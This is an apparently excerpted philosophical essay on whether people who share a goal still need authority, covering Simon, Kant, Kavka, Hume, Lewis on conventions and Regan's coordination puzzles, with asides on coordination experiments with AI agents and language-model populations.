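Simon thought that authority has a more basic function than choosing among means. Someone has to look after the common good as a whole while the members look after their own parts of it.

Simon starts from an example in Aquinas. A judge condemns a murderer to death, and the murderer's wife wants her husband to live. Aquinas thinks both are right to want what they want, because the judge is responsible for the whole community and the wife for her family. In Simon's terms, the wife intends the common good "formally", since she is doing what the community needs wives to do, but not "materially", since what she wants is not what the common good requires in this case.

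An army officer comes closer to sharing an objective with his superiors. They order him to hold a position at all costs, and he obeys because he wants his side to win. The high command judges whether victory depends on the position, so he does not have to. If the high command falls silent, he must both defend the position and decide whether the war as a whole requires him to defend it, counterattack or withdraw. Simon remarks that only the strongest characters can overcome the helplessness this causes.

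Simon thinks a group does better when some members concentrate on one part of its work than when everyone attends to the whole all the time. He gives the example of two Latin teachers at a school. One is so devoted to his subject that he would turn every pupil into a Latin scholar if he could. The other always weighs Latin against mathematics, modern languages, sport and sleep, and recommends it only as part of a balanced programme. Simon thinks the devoted teacher does more for the school, provided that someone else is responsible for the balance. Likewise, a government's departments need a cabinet above them, even if every official is competent and disinterested, because each department attends only to its own task.

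Here too, the members of a group can act together as the authority. Simon describes pioneers who work in scattered places and meet every second day to decide common matters by majority. They each attend to their own work between meetings and consider the whole when they meet. A committee of teachers could run a school in the same way, although specialists find it hard to put aside the habits of their specialty. Simon thinks this difficulty explains the rule that non-experts should control experts.

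People who start with the same goal can end up with different ones when they divide the work. All the teachers in a school may begin by wanting the pupils to have a good education. Once each treats his own subject as the goal, they prefer different timetables, because an extra hour of Latin means an hour less of something else. They then need someone to settle the conflict.

Simon calls this function "most essential" and denies that it makes up for any defect. But his argument rests largely on the limits of attention. A teacher who could devote himself fully to Latin while keeping the whole curriculum in mind would not need a headmaster to keep track of it for him. Simon also replies that a society in which everyone aimed only at the good of the whole would be uniform and lifeless. That claim concerns the value of variety and gives no reason to think such people would fail to coordinate.

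### Kant's public judge

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant based his argument for the state on rights rather than on a common end. He is the leading figure in a tradition which holds that freedom in society requires a state to enforce it, however good people are. *Domination and enforcement* contrasts this tradition with Madison's view. In section 44 of the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Kant says that people without a public legal order can never be secure against violence from one another, even if they are well disposed and love what is right. Each has a right to do what seems right and good to him, without deferring to anyone else's opinion. When two of them disagree about their rights, no judge has the authority to give a verdict that binds them both.

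*Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter by the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, explains what Kant thinks people who want the same thing still lack without an authority. If someone fences off an unowned field, everyone else acquires a duty to stay out, even though they never agreed to it. Only a law made in everyone's name can give one person the power to impose such a duty on others. People also lack assurance that others will respect their property, and an impartial way to apply general rights to particular cases. A legislature supplies the law, an executive the assurance, and a judiciary the impartial judgment.

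Part of this argument is that someone has to decide which rule people will follow. As Ripstein explains, holding an apple in your hand is an obvious way of taking control of it, but there are several conflicting accounts of what it means to take control of land. A legal system has to pick one, much as it picks a side of the road for driving, because people can respect each other's land only if they use the same test of who holds it.

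Kant's argument about assurance concerns coercion. He holds that people are obliged to leave others' property alone only if they have assurance that others will leave theirs alone. Ripstein distinguishes this from Hobbes's strategic problem of who performs first. Kant's problem is what people are entitled to demand of one another, and it exists even if nobody would cheat. If a sympathetic neighbour never touches my things, I still keep them only because she chooses to leave them alone, and she could change her mind.

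Baxley (2017), in *Why Even Kantian Angels Need the State*, considers the extreme case of perfectly virtuous people who always do their duty because it is their duty. She argues that they would still need a state with the power to coerce them, even though it would never have to use that power. Without a state, their freedom would depend on each other's good will and so would not be guaranteed.

This matters much less to a group that cares only about a common result than to people who have separate lives and possessions to protect. If the members of a rescue team want only to find a missing child, none of them needs to defend a claim to a rope against the others. Whoever can use it best should have it. They may still disagree about who that is, but then, as in the siege, they need only a decision.

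### Kavka's quarrelling angels

In his paper on morally perfect people, first published in 1995, Kavka set out to refute Madison's claim that angels would need no government. He defines a government as a body that claims the right to enforce its decisions and usually has the power to do so. His angels are morally blameless but have human limits. Even if they accept the same moral principles, they can disagree about what a moral term means, how far a principle extends, or how to apply it to a case.

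Many angels would settle such disagreements by compromise, but some may sincerely rank another moral principle above peaceful agreement and accept a settlement only on their own terms. Kavka calls them uncompromisers. He assumes that people tend to adopt dispositions that succeed, and concludes that uncompromisers will gradually displace compromisers until the angels are locked in disputes that nobody can end. He adapts this reasoning from a biological model by Richard Dawkins, replacing genetic inheritance with learning. Since there is more than one blameless way to live, he thinks angels can copy the more successful ones without doing wrong.

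Kavka's conclusion that compromise collapses completely holds only if angels would rather quarrel for ever than give way. Suppose an angel values getting her own way at 4, a compromise at 2 and giving in at 0. An uncompromiser who meets a compromiser gets 4, where a compromiser would have got 2. Two uncompromisers who meet quarrel without end. If each values that quarrel at 1, refusing to compromise is better whoever the other party is, so uncompromisers take over and everyone ends up with 1 per dispute instead of 2. If each values the quarrel at −2, giving in to an uncompromiser is better than fighting one. Refusing is then no longer better than compromising once half of the population refuses, so compromisers survive.

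Kavka considers whether angels could control the uncompromisers without an authority. Some might act as avengers, who compromise with most people but not with those who have refused to compromise with them. Others might act as guardians, who ostracise wrongdoers even when they were not the victims. He allows that, over a very long time, the population might swing between control by uncompromisers and control by avengers. He also cites a formal study of sanctions by third parties, but notes that its result depends on quite restrictive assumptions.

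Government is meant to do better because its decisions are final and it has enough force to make resistance futile in most cases. An angel who accepts part of what she wanted can then expect her opponents to keep to the terms as well. A fine would not deter an angel with a sacred cause, just as it would not deter the commanders in the siege, but she has more reason to give up if she knows that resisting will not advance the cause at all.

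The angels could instead set up binding arbitration and promise to obey it. Kavka replies that angels who value something else more than agreement or promise-keeping will refuse to promise, or will break the promise when that value is at stake. If the arbitrators can back their decisions with force, they already amount to a government.

Kavka's angels all want to do what is right, but they do not share an objective in the strict sense. Two angels who rank liberty and equality differently will rank outcomes differently, so each will think the outcome is worse when the other prevails.

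### The ideal anarchists

Several philosophers defend Madison. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued for socialism by asking readers to imagine friends on a camping trip who share their equipment and skills without anyone demanding extra pay. He also held that a truly just society would not need to force people to pay taxes for the sake of equality. In *Why not anarchism?* (*Politics, Philosophy and Economics*, 2022), Brennan and Freiman adapt the camping trip to argue against the state.

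In one story, nobody is in charge of a campsite and everyone behaves well. Then a camper called Sylvia says she cannot count on the others' good will, and asks for some campers to carry sharp sticks and enforce the rules. The two who take the job demand payment. Another camper, without good evidence, accuses a friend of stealing apples. The campers split into parties that compete for control of the sticks. By the end, the camp resembles a state, and each step towards it began with distrust or some other moral failing. The story does not prove that good people could never need a state, but it puts the burden on those who think they could to describe a need that does not begin with a moral failing.

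The political philosopher John Rawls thought that even people with a sense of justice might need an authority. They want to do their share if others do theirs, but they may not be able to see whether others are doing so, and Rawls thought that only an enforced rule could reassure them. Brennan and Freiman reply that a contract could work instead. Suppose that draining a meadow costs $100,000 and would be worth more than $100 to each of 1,000 neighbours. An organiser asks each of them for $100. If too few pay, she returns the money with a bonus of $10. A neighbour who pays gains $10 if the project fails and gets the drained meadow if it succeeds. Since the project needs every contribution, paying is better for each neighbour whatever the others do.

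If a project doesn't need every neighbour to contribute, a selfish one might wait for others to pay. Brennan and Freiman answer that just people have no wish to do this. Some neighbours might still fear that the organiser will run off with the money, but voters have to take the same risk with politicians. These are good replies to Rawls, because his just citizens lack only information about one another and don't need anyone to punish them once they have it.

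The disagreement with Kavka is harder to settle. Brennan and Freiman doubt that people who force their own terms on everyone else are morally perfect. In a blog post, *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?*, Brennan adds that Kavka's argument requires a dispute in which good people may permissibly fight and others have no better way to stop them than creating a state. He can imagine such a case, in which the film villain Thanos makes 95% of people believe that everyone else is a murderer who must die at once, but he doubts that ordinary life contains any.

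But a person who sincerely believes that an arbitrator's ruling will cost innocent lives may refuse to accept it, and that doesn't obviously make her a worse person. Brennan and Freiman can rule out this case by stipulating that good people always accept peaceful settlements, but then they are assuming their conclusion.

Their other reply does not depend on how goodness is defined. Suppose two parties of uncompromising angels hold an election for control of the state. If the losers accept the result, they could have accepted a vote without a state. If they reject it, the state has only given them something more valuable to fight over. Kavka could answer that an established government has enough force to put down the losers. But the difficulty would then arise earlier, when the angels create that government and decide which of them will command its force.

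Brennan and Freiman admit that both sides are speculating about how people who want the same thing would behave. They argue that if anarchism and an authority would work about equally well, anarchism is preferable, because coercion is presumed wrong unless it can be justified. They accept that this presumption settles the matter only in that case.

### Coercion or decision

The ideal anarchists reject a body with a monopoly of force, but not authority in the broad sense. The good campers follow traditional rules or discuss new ones, and when there is no time for discussion, a few of them propose rules that the rest accept. Brennan and Freiman also recommend private arbitration, and note that baseball players and their teams already use it to settle salary disputes. A player who accepts a lower salary than he thinks fair because the arbitrators chose it is under authority in Simon's sense.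 Kavka's notes cite a 1990 talk by the philosopher David Gauthier titled "Authority without Coercion", a phrase that would suit this position well.

Only some of these arguments require an authority that can punish. Without that power, Simon's family could still follow a vote, and his drivers could still follow a published rule, since none of them gains by driving on the other side alone. The pilot of Aquinas's ship and the rulers Finnis describes would be just as useful to people who want to reach their goal. Kant's judge could still say who is right, but could not give the guarantee that Kant and Baxley require. Kavka's government would become the voluntary arbitration that he rejects. He starts from honest disagreement, which calls for a decision, and concludes that coercion is needed only because some of his angels care more about their own causes than about settling the dispute.

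People with a shared objective have no such separate causes, so Simon's argument applies to them more directly than Kant's or Kavka's. The weakest step in Simon's argument is the claim that unity of judgment must come from either unanimity or authority. Drivers may keep to the left merely because each expects the others to, even if nobody has made a rule and they don't all think left is better. If conventions can reliably coordinate people in this way, good people need authority less often than Simon thought.

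## How conventions coordinate people without anyone in charge

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume gives the example of two men who row a boat together without a leader. They "do it by an agreement or convention, tho' they have never given promises". The boat moves smoothly if they pull in rhythm, but otherwise they waste effort. Neither cares much how fast they row, so each keeps adjusting to the rate he expects from the other.

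Two rowers can match each other's pace without a leader only if they don't both overcorrect. Suppose A pulls 20 strokes a minute and B pulls 28. If each moves a quarter of the way towards the other's rate, they go to 22 and 26, then to 23 and 25, and soon row together. If each switches completely to the other's rate, they swap rates and are as far apart as before.

The rowers pose a problem for Yves Simon's claim that united action needs either unanimity or authority. Neither man directs the other. Simon could reply that they are unanimous, since once in rhythm both judge that this is the rate to row at. But he also held that when several means would work, people agree on one only by chance. Many rates would work for the rowers, and they still reliably agree on one because each man's rowing shapes what the other expects. So even if a convention is a kind of unanimity, it can reliably settle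 a choice among several means, which Simon thought required authority.

Hume explains property, money and language as conventions. With property, each person leaves others' goods alone as long as they do the same, and the rule gains force slowly as people discover the trouble that comes from breaking it. Hobbes thought people left the state of nature by making a covenant, but Hume thinks that promises themselves depend on a convention, so they cannot explain how the first conventions began. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), the most notable feature of Hume's account may be that it explains social order without a covenant or a central authority.

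Property is a harder case than rowing because a thief, unlike a rower, can gain by breaking the rule. Hume accepts that people would not need rules of property if they were benevolent enough or had plenty of everything, but two rowers would need a shared rhythm even if they were perfectly benevolent.

### Options that stand out

The economist Thomas Schelling studied people who, unlike the rowers, cannot watch each other. He asked 42 people to choose heads or tails and told them they would win if their answer matched an unseen partner's. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails. Two people drawn at random from this group would have matched 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. Schelling also asked his students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. According to the American Economic Association, many chose noon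 at the clock in Grand Central Station.

When two players must each name heads or tails and win only if their answers match, heads is a focal point. It is no better than tails, but people usually mention it first, and each player can expect the other to have noticed this. David Lewis explains in *Convention* (1969) why that is enough for people to coordinate. Some may pick the option that stands out because they have no better reason for choosing. Others may pick it because they expect people to do this, or because they expect others to expect it. Once enough people have such expectations, each of them has a good reason to choose the focal point, even if nobody would actually have picked it for lack of a better reason.

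Focal points become less reliable as groups grow. If each of ten people has the same six-in-seven chance of saying heads as Schelling's subjects, all ten will say it only 21% of the time. Conflicting interests also weaken focal points, though people with a shared objective don't have this problem. The economist Vincent Crawford and colleagues found in 2008 that when two players each earned slightly more from a different way of matching, they could do worse than if they had chosen at random. In some of their games, a 2% difference in pay was enough.

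Lewis points out that an option can stand out by being uniquely bad. The lever game, which computer scientists devised to test artificial agents, depends on this. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, each receives its payoff, which is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing.

Suppose two players must pull the same lever to earn anything, and nine levers pay 1.0 while one odd lever pays 0.9. Partners who can practise together should settle on a lever that pays 1.0. Strangers can't tell which of the nine to choose, and if each picks one of them at random, they match one time in nine and average about 0.11. If both pull the odd lever, they get 0.9 every time. The odd lever would still be the better choice for strangers if only two levers paid 1.0, since guessing between those would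 earn 0.5 on average.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) compares two ways of training agents for this game and tests them "zero-shot", meaning with partners they have never trained with. In self-play, an agent practises with its own training partner. These pairs settled on one of the nine better levers and scored 1.0 in training, but failed completely with agents from other training runs, which had settled on different levers. In other-play, the training program keeps swapping the identities of levers that are otherwise alike, so an agent cannot rely on any particular one of the nine. These agents all learned to pull the 0.9 lever and scored just as well with new partners.

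An agent trained by other-play still gets nothing if its partner pulls one of the other levers, so the method works only if the designers of both agents have adopted it or another method with the same result. The follow-up *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) therefore treats the problem as finding an algorithm to recommend to all the players. This removes the need for a director during the game but leaves open how the designers come to follow the same recommendation.

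The result also assumes that nothing else distinguishes the levers. People who saw them numbered from 1 to 10 might all choose number 1 and earn the full 1.0. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a version for language models that removes both kinds of clue by giving every lever the same reward and each player its own scrambled numbering, which stays fixed from round to round. With ten levers, two players choosing at random would take ten rounds on average to match for the first time. After that, each could keep choosing the lever that had worked.

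### How a precedent becomes a convention

Lewis argues that conventions grow out of this kind of repetition. His example comes from his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off all local calls after three minutes. If both people called back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. As in the two-job case, one person had to call and the other had to wait. Residents developed the convention that the original caller would call back.

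1. Two people solve the problem once, perhaps by luck. The original caller happens to call back while the other waits.
2. This success is a precedent. The next time a call is cut off, each has some reason to expect the other to do the same again.
3. That expectation gives each a reason to do his part. The caller should call if the other is going to wait, and the other should wait if the caller is going to call.
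4. They succeed again, which adds another precedent and strengthens the expectation.

A convention can work no matter how people first came to coordinate. Lewis imagines four campers who keep searching the same ground for firewood until they agree that each will always take a different direction. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and a newcomer has replaced one of them. Everyone still goes the usual way, because each knows that he will have that ground to himself. The explicit agreement has become a convention, which works even for the newcomer, who never agreed to it.

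A precedent can be ambiguous. Suppose I telephoned you yesterday, we were cut off, and I called back. Today you telephone me and we are cut off again. If yesterday's rule was that I call back, I should call again, but if it was that the original caller calls back, you should. More cases usually resolve the ambiguity. Anyone who had seen many restored calls in Oberlin would know that the original caller called back.

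Lewis's full definition covers a regularity in how a population behaves when it repeatedly faces the same kind of situation. The table applies its clauses to driving on the right in the United States.

| What a convention requires | Driving on the right |
|---|---|
| Everyone conforms. | Drivers keep right. |
| Everyone expects everyone else to conform. | Each driver expects oncoming cars to keep to their own right. |
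| Everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions. | All drivers want everyone on one side and dread a mixture. |
| Everyone prefers general conformity, provided that at least all but one conform. | If all the others keep right, each driver wants to keep right too, and wants any single exception to fall into line. |
| Everyone would feel the same about some alternative regularity that is incompatible with this one. | If the others kept left, each driver would want everyone to keep left. |
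| All of this is common knowledge. | Drivers know these things, know that other drivers know them, and so on. |

The third clause rules out a conflict like the one between the two fishers. The fourth rules out cases where each person is content with his own choice but wants someone else to act differently. Lewis's example is people who dress like the majority but want a few others to dress differently, so that they have someone to sneer at. The fifth makes the convention arbitrary, since another rule could have served the same purpose.

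Philosophers have disputed almost every part of the definition. Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions. Margaret Gilbert objects that sending a thank-you note after dinner may be a convention in a social circle where few people still do it. Tyler Burge imagines an isolated society that believes its language is the only possible one, and argues that its members still speak it by convention. Both objections concern the meaning of the word "convention" and cast little doubt on how conventions coordinate people, since a driver who expects oncoming cars to keep right has enough reason to keep right too, whether or not he knows that people elsewhere keep left.

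Police also punish people who drive on the wrong side, but Lewis thinks this "makes no important difference". Suppose avoiding a collision is worth 100 to a driver and the fine for keeping left is 5. He does best to drive on the same side as everyone else, even if that means keeping left and paying the fine, so the fine doesn't change which side he chooses. Police may still be useful against drunk or reckless drivers, but such drivers have stopped acting on the common interest in avoiding collisions.

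### Conventions among language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models would form conventions by themselves. Most of the populations had 24 agents, all copies of one model. In each interaction, the program paired two agents at random and asked each to pick one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five interactions, but its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a population, and it received no reward for wider agreement.

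Every population came to use a single name. With three of the four models, this happened by the fifteenth round of play across the population, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, at a similar speed, as did agents choosing from 26 letters. No agent proposed a name for the whole group or told others what to do.

In trials with only two names, Q and M, the agents running on Llama 3.1 almost always repeated a name that had just matched their partner's and switched after a mismatch. If two agents that had just failed to match met again immediately, both would usually switch, and they would match only about 5% of the time. In a population, most agents meet a different partner next, so a name that happens to be slightly more common spreads.

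The population tended to settle on the name M over Q, even though agents with no memory showed no significant preference, choosing M 50.8% of the time. By the third interaction, the figure was 56.3%. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, chose M next 84.8% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then M chose Q only 45.1% of the time. This small asymmetry grew as agents interacted. Ashery and colleagues call the result a collective bias, which could not have been found by testing one agent on its first move. The bias did no harm here because the letters were equally good, but where one option is worse, a similar bias could make a whole population settle on it.

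The researchers then took populations that already agreed on a name and added agents that always used the other one. With enough of these committed agents, all the others switched to that name. The number needed varied widely. In one case with Llama 3, a single committed agent in a population of 48 (2%) was enough, while with Llama 2 it could take 67%. A weak convention among Llama 3.1 agents collapsed without any committed agents. In earlier experiments with people, Damon Centola and colleagues found a threshold of about 25%. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and differ too much to infer a threshold for newer models.

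Critics argued that such results cannot be distinguished from data leakage, in which models reproduce accounts of similar experiments from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery's team accepted that more work is needed. Published accounts of naming games are unlikely to teach a model to favour M over Q after two failures, so leakage explains the collective bias poorly. It explains the agreement itself better, because models could easily have learned from human writing to repeat what worked. But people also learn from others how to form conventions, and the agents coordinated without a director either way.

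The experiment does not show that the agents could have agreed on a name without any outside help. The researchers fixed the list of names, the rewards and the rules for pairing agents, so every agent knew from the start what counted as success. The agents in each population were also copies of one model, and Ballestero and colleagues found that copies match each other unusually often. Agents built on different models might take longer to agree, or might interpret the same signal in conflicting ways.

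### What an authority adds to a convention

The legal philosophers Leslie Green and Chaim Gans hold that conventions coordinate people and that commands add little. Green made the case in *Law, Co-ordination, and the Common Good* (1983) and *Authority and Convention* (1985). People already have reason to follow an existing convention without being told to. An official announcement may start a new one, but only because each person who hears it expects the others to act on it, and a sufficiently conspicuous billboard could do the same. If obeying means doing something because an authority has directed it, people who would have followed the billboard just as readily are not obeying the official.

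Joseph Raz and others reply that an authority can do things that are difficult by convention alone, such as picking a solution where none stands out, quickly replacing one solution with another, and settling disputes about which convention holds. Oberlin's telephone company, for instance, could have printed a rule about returning calls in its directory on the day it introduced the three-minute limit. Nobody would then have had to work out from yesterday's call whether the rule was that I should ring back or that the original caller should.

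Both sides can accept that authority may rest on convention. Lewis describes firms that want to keep their prices similar but cannot legally agree on them. They may come to follow a price leader, one firm that changes its price first. The others then match its price even if they would have chosen a slightly different one, which makes the leader an authority in the broad sense, although nobody appointed it. Morrison's *Law Is the Command of the Sovereign* similarly defines the sovereign as the source of signals that a population has become locked into following. Morrison also argues that law depends on force, but his definition suggests that people follow a ruler's signals because they have come to expect one another to do so.

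#### A new problem

Suppose a flood cuts off a town, and ten volunteers have to gather at one building to fill sandbags. The school, the church and the fire station are all suitable. If one building stands out as clearly as heads did for Schelling's subjects, each volunteer has a six-in-seven chance of going there, but the chance that all ten will is only about one in five. An announcement naming the school would bring them together.

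Green could answer that a light in the school window would work equally well, which is true if only one building has a light on. If somebody lights up the church too, the volunteers again don't know which building to choose. They need a single recognised source of signals, such as a mayor, a radio station or a rule about lights. By the broad definition, any of these is an authority if the volunteers follow it even when they would have picked another building. Green and Gans therefore argue more persuasively against the need for somebody to give orders than against the need for an authority of some kind.

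#### An urgent problem

Conventions form slowly because people need time to build up precedents, but a group that already has a convention can use it at once. When an ambulance comes up behind a line of cars, the drivers pull over to the usual side without waiting for instructions, and an official who tried to direct each of them would probably slow them down. Urgency is therefore a reason to rely on an authority mainly when the problem is also new.

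Even when a group needs someone to decide, that person need not hold any office. If a swimmer is drowning, a bystander who shouts "you fetch the rope, I'll go in" can divide the work in a second. But this can fail if two bystanders shout different instructions. A lifeguard is useful partly because the others know in advance whose instructions to follow.

#### A bad convention that has become fixed

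If the hunters in a stag hunt always go off separately to catch rabbits, Lewis counts that as a convention, even though they would all eat better if they hunted together. None of them gains by being the first to change, so a bad convention can persist for the same reason a good one does.

Swedish drivers kept left until 1967, although drivers in neighbouring countries kept right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. Suppose meeting an oncoming car is worth 10 to a driver if both keep right, 9 if both keep left and 0 if they choose differently. A driver then gains by switching to the right only if he expects more than about 47% of the others to keep right. Drivers can therefore stay on the left indefinitely, even if they all know that the right would be better.

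A committed minority can sometimes overturn a convention, as some of the language models did in Ashery and colleagues' experiment, but its members have to accept many failures first. The models lost 50 points for a mismatch, while on a road a mismatch would mean a head-on collision. Drivers therefore need a way to switch sides all at once. They could in theory agree on a date among themselves, but with millions of drivers somebody has to propose one, and everyone has to know that the others have heard it and will act on it.

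The Swedish government coordinated the switch to driving on the right by choosing Sunday 3 September 1967 and publicising the date heavily. About 83% of voters had opposed the change in a referendum twelve years earlier, so the decision was not unanimous, and precedent favoured driving on the left. This is Raz's strongest kind of case, but Green and Gans can still explain why the order worked. A driver who had voted against the change had good reason to keep right that Sunday because he expected oncoming cars to do the same.

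## When the same goal leaves each agent unsure what to do

Conventions usually need repeated encounters before they take hold. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, the philosopher Donald Regan (1980) describes two agents who have to coordinate once, without communicating. One way of coordinating is plainly better than the other, but Regan shows that agents can all want the best result, each do the best thing open to them, and still end up with a worse one.

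The agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button they can push or leave alone, and neither can influence the other. They care only about how good the overall result is, so each cell of the table needs just one number.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

Whiff and Poof are both act-utilitarians, who hold that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. If both push their buttons, the result is 10. It would have been 0 if Whiff had not pushed, so he acted rightly, and the same is true of Poof. When neither pushes, the result is 6. It would have been 0 if Whiff alone had pushed, so he again acted rightly, as did Poof. Each did the best he could given what the other did, but the result is 4 lower than if both had pushed.

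When a group achieves the best result it can, each agent is acting rightly, because no one could improve the result by changing only his own act. But every agent can also be acting rightly when the group achieves a worse result.

The commanders in the siege disagreed about the facts, and Kavka's angels disagreed about what mattered most. Whiff and Poof agree on the facts, on what matters most, and on the best plan, which is for both of them to push. But Whiff's judgment that they should both push doesn't yet make it right for him to push, because that depends on what Poof does. This casts doubt on Yves Simon's view that good and well-informed people would reliably unite if only one means served their end.

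Regan takes a larger case from Gerald Barnes. A dictator would fall if 500 of his 1,000 subjects rose up together, but his police would kill anyone who tried to organise a rising, and a smaller one would fail and get the rebels killed. If nobody rebels, everybody acts rightly, since a lone rebel would only get himself killed. Jan Narveson suggested that someone could start the rising by running through the streets with a gun. Regan replies that this would work only if 499 others joined in, and nobody has a reason to join unless he expects hundreds of others to do the same. In a group of this size, a small change in people's willingness to rebel greatly changes the chance of success. If each subject independently rebels with probability 45%, the chance that at least 500 do so is below 0.1%, but it rises above 99.9% if that probability is 55%.

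### Why standard game theory does not pick the better outcome

Game theorists call problems like Whiff and Poof's Hi-Lo games. In a common version, two players each choose High or Low without communicating. Each receives 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. High seems the obvious choice, but standard game theory has trouble explaining why it is the rational one.

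The theory's main tool is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would do better by changing only his own. Both players choosing High is an equilibrium, but so is both choosing Low. Regan's game has a third equilibrium, in which each agent pushes with probability 3/8. Whiff's expected payoff is then 3.75 whether he pushes or not, so he has no reason to change.

Whiff should push if he thinks the chance that Poof will push is above 3/8. To estimate that chance, he has to consider what Poof expects him to do, which depends on what Poof thinks Whiff expects, and so on. Common knowledge that both are rational doesn't help, because a rational agent does whichever he is confident the other will do. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added a principle called payoff dominance, by which players prefer an equilibrium that is better for all of them. This gives the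 right answer here, but it is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from each player doing the best he can given what he expects.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that rational agents of good will who understood the situation would choose as if they had planned together. Regan agrees that Whiff and Poof obviously should push. But he points out that Mackie's argument never uses the act-utilitarian principle, so it cannot show that the principle requires them to push.

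Whiff might instead treat Poof as equally likely to push or not. He then expects 5 from pushing and 3 from holding back, so he pushes, and Poof does the same. But this success depends on the numbers. Suppose the result is 5 instead of 0 when Whiff pushes and Poof doesn't. Whiff now expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from holding back, while Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from holding back. So Whiff pushes, Poof doesn't, and they get 5, which is less than the 10 they would get if both pushed or the 6 if neither did.

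Most sensible people given Whiff and Poof's task would probably push without hesitation. The argument shows that their success must depend on something besides the shared goal and each person's skill in pursuing it.

### Whether utilitarians can rely on promises

Agreeing to push may not settle the matter. D. H. Hodgson had already argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that act-utilitarians could not rely on agreements. More generally, he argued that acting on their principle "would probably have worse consequences" than acting on more specific moral rules, even if nobody misapplied it (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15*).

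Hodgson imagines a society in which everyone is a rational act-utilitarian and everyone knows it. Suppose A promises to meet B. A will go only if going has the best consequences, and his promise can make going more valuable only by leading B to expect him. B knows this, so he won't expect A unless he already thinks A has a reason to go. The promise therefore gives A no new reason to go and B no new reason to expect him. The same reasoning applies to telling the truth, which is useful only if the hearer believes it, and the hearer has no reason to believe the speaker unless he expects the speaker to tell the truth.

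David Lewis replied to Hodgson in "Utilitarianism and Truthfulness" (1972). He imagines two act-utilitarians in separate rooms, each with a red and a green button, where the result is good only if both push the same colour. One sends the message "I pushed red". If Hodgson is right, the message gives the other no reason to push red. Lewis objects that Hodgson tacitly assumes the agents know only what is stated in the example. They may also know that people like them tell the truth in such situations. Utilitarians can have this knowledge consistently, because a speaker who expects to be believed does best to tell the truth, and a hearer who expects the truth does best to believe it.

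Lewis's reply shows how truthfulness could continue among such people, but not how it could begin. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that we have to know whether general truth-telling is possible before we can ask whether any particular message deserves belief. Lewis could answer that a few lucky successes might set a precedent, as they can for other conventions.

Regan agrees with Hodgson's critics that act-utilitarians can use agreements, but he denies that they must. Suppose Whiff and Poof agree to push. Whiff should keep the agreement if Poof keeps it and break it if Poof breaks it. They can therefore both break it and get 6 without either acting wrongly.

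Peter Singer argued that even a slight tendency to believe a speaker would grow, because it would give the speaker a little more reason to be truthful. Regan replies that the hearer might pay no attention. Mackie imagined calling "Go to your left!" to someone he was about to bump into on the pavement. In a society where nobody had ever used speech to communicate, Regan says, the other person would have better reason to think that Mackie was exercising his throat. People who share a language run little risk of this, but they can rely on each other's words because they have an established practice as well as a common goal.

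Hodgson also argued that a ruler known to be an act-utilitarian could not deter crime. Suppose there are ten occasions on which someone might offend. After the tenth, punishment can no longer deter anyone, so the ruler won't punish. Everyone knows this, so punishing the ninth offence cannot deter the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier offence. Regan finds the mistake in an unstated assumption that nothing the ruler does can change what people expect of him. If seeing one offender punished makes people more afraid of punishment, punishing does some good and a utilitarian has a reason to do it.

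### Asking what we should do

Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold traced the problem in Hi-Lo to the question each player asks. If Whiff asks what he should do given what Poof will do, he can't decide until he has predicted Poof's choice. In team reasoning, each player starts by asking "What should we do?" A version close to one that Gold and Sugden set out in 2007 has four steps.

1. Whiff and Poof are members of a group, and each identifies with it.
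2. Each wants the group's result to be as good as possible.
3. One combination of acts, both pushing, has a better result than any other.
4. Each should therefore do his part in that combination, and Whiff's part is to push.

Whiff still needs to know something about Poof, but it's enough to know that Poof reasons in the same way. He can then work out that Poof will push, without needing a separate forecast.

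Hayward (2023) argues in *Doing Our Best* that moral agents have a reason to think like this, because what each can achieve depends on what the others will do, which depends partly on what the others think they ought to do. Moral guidance therefore can't consist only of reacting to the world as one finds it. Hayward still keeps a place for the individual question, and holds that people have two fundamental kinds of reasons, as individuals and as members of a team. An agent who pushed only because "we" should push would get nothing if the other agent left his button alone.

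Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, is designed to deal with unwilling partners. Each agent goes through five steps.

1. He holds himself ready to do his part in the best plan for the co-operators, whoever they turn out to be.
2. He identifies the other agents who are willing to co-operate, understand the situation and can identify their fellow co-operators.
3. He finds out what everyone else is doing, or how they would respond to the co-operators.
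4. He works out the best plan for the co-operators in view of how the others behave.
5. He does his part in that plan.

If Whiff and Poof both follow these steps correctly, they both push. If Poof is unwilling and doesn't push, Whiff finds this out and doesn't push either, so they get 6 rather than 0. Whiff is then in effect a group of one, and he does what an act-utilitarian would do.

Regan also proves that no rule about acts alone can always achieve both results. Suppose a rule tells each agent only whether to push, depending on what the other does, and always leads a person who follows it to the best result he can get. When Poof doesn't push, the rule must allow Whiff not to push, since pushing would give 0. It must likewise allow Poof not to push when Whiff doesn't. So if neither pushes, both have followed the rule but get only 6.

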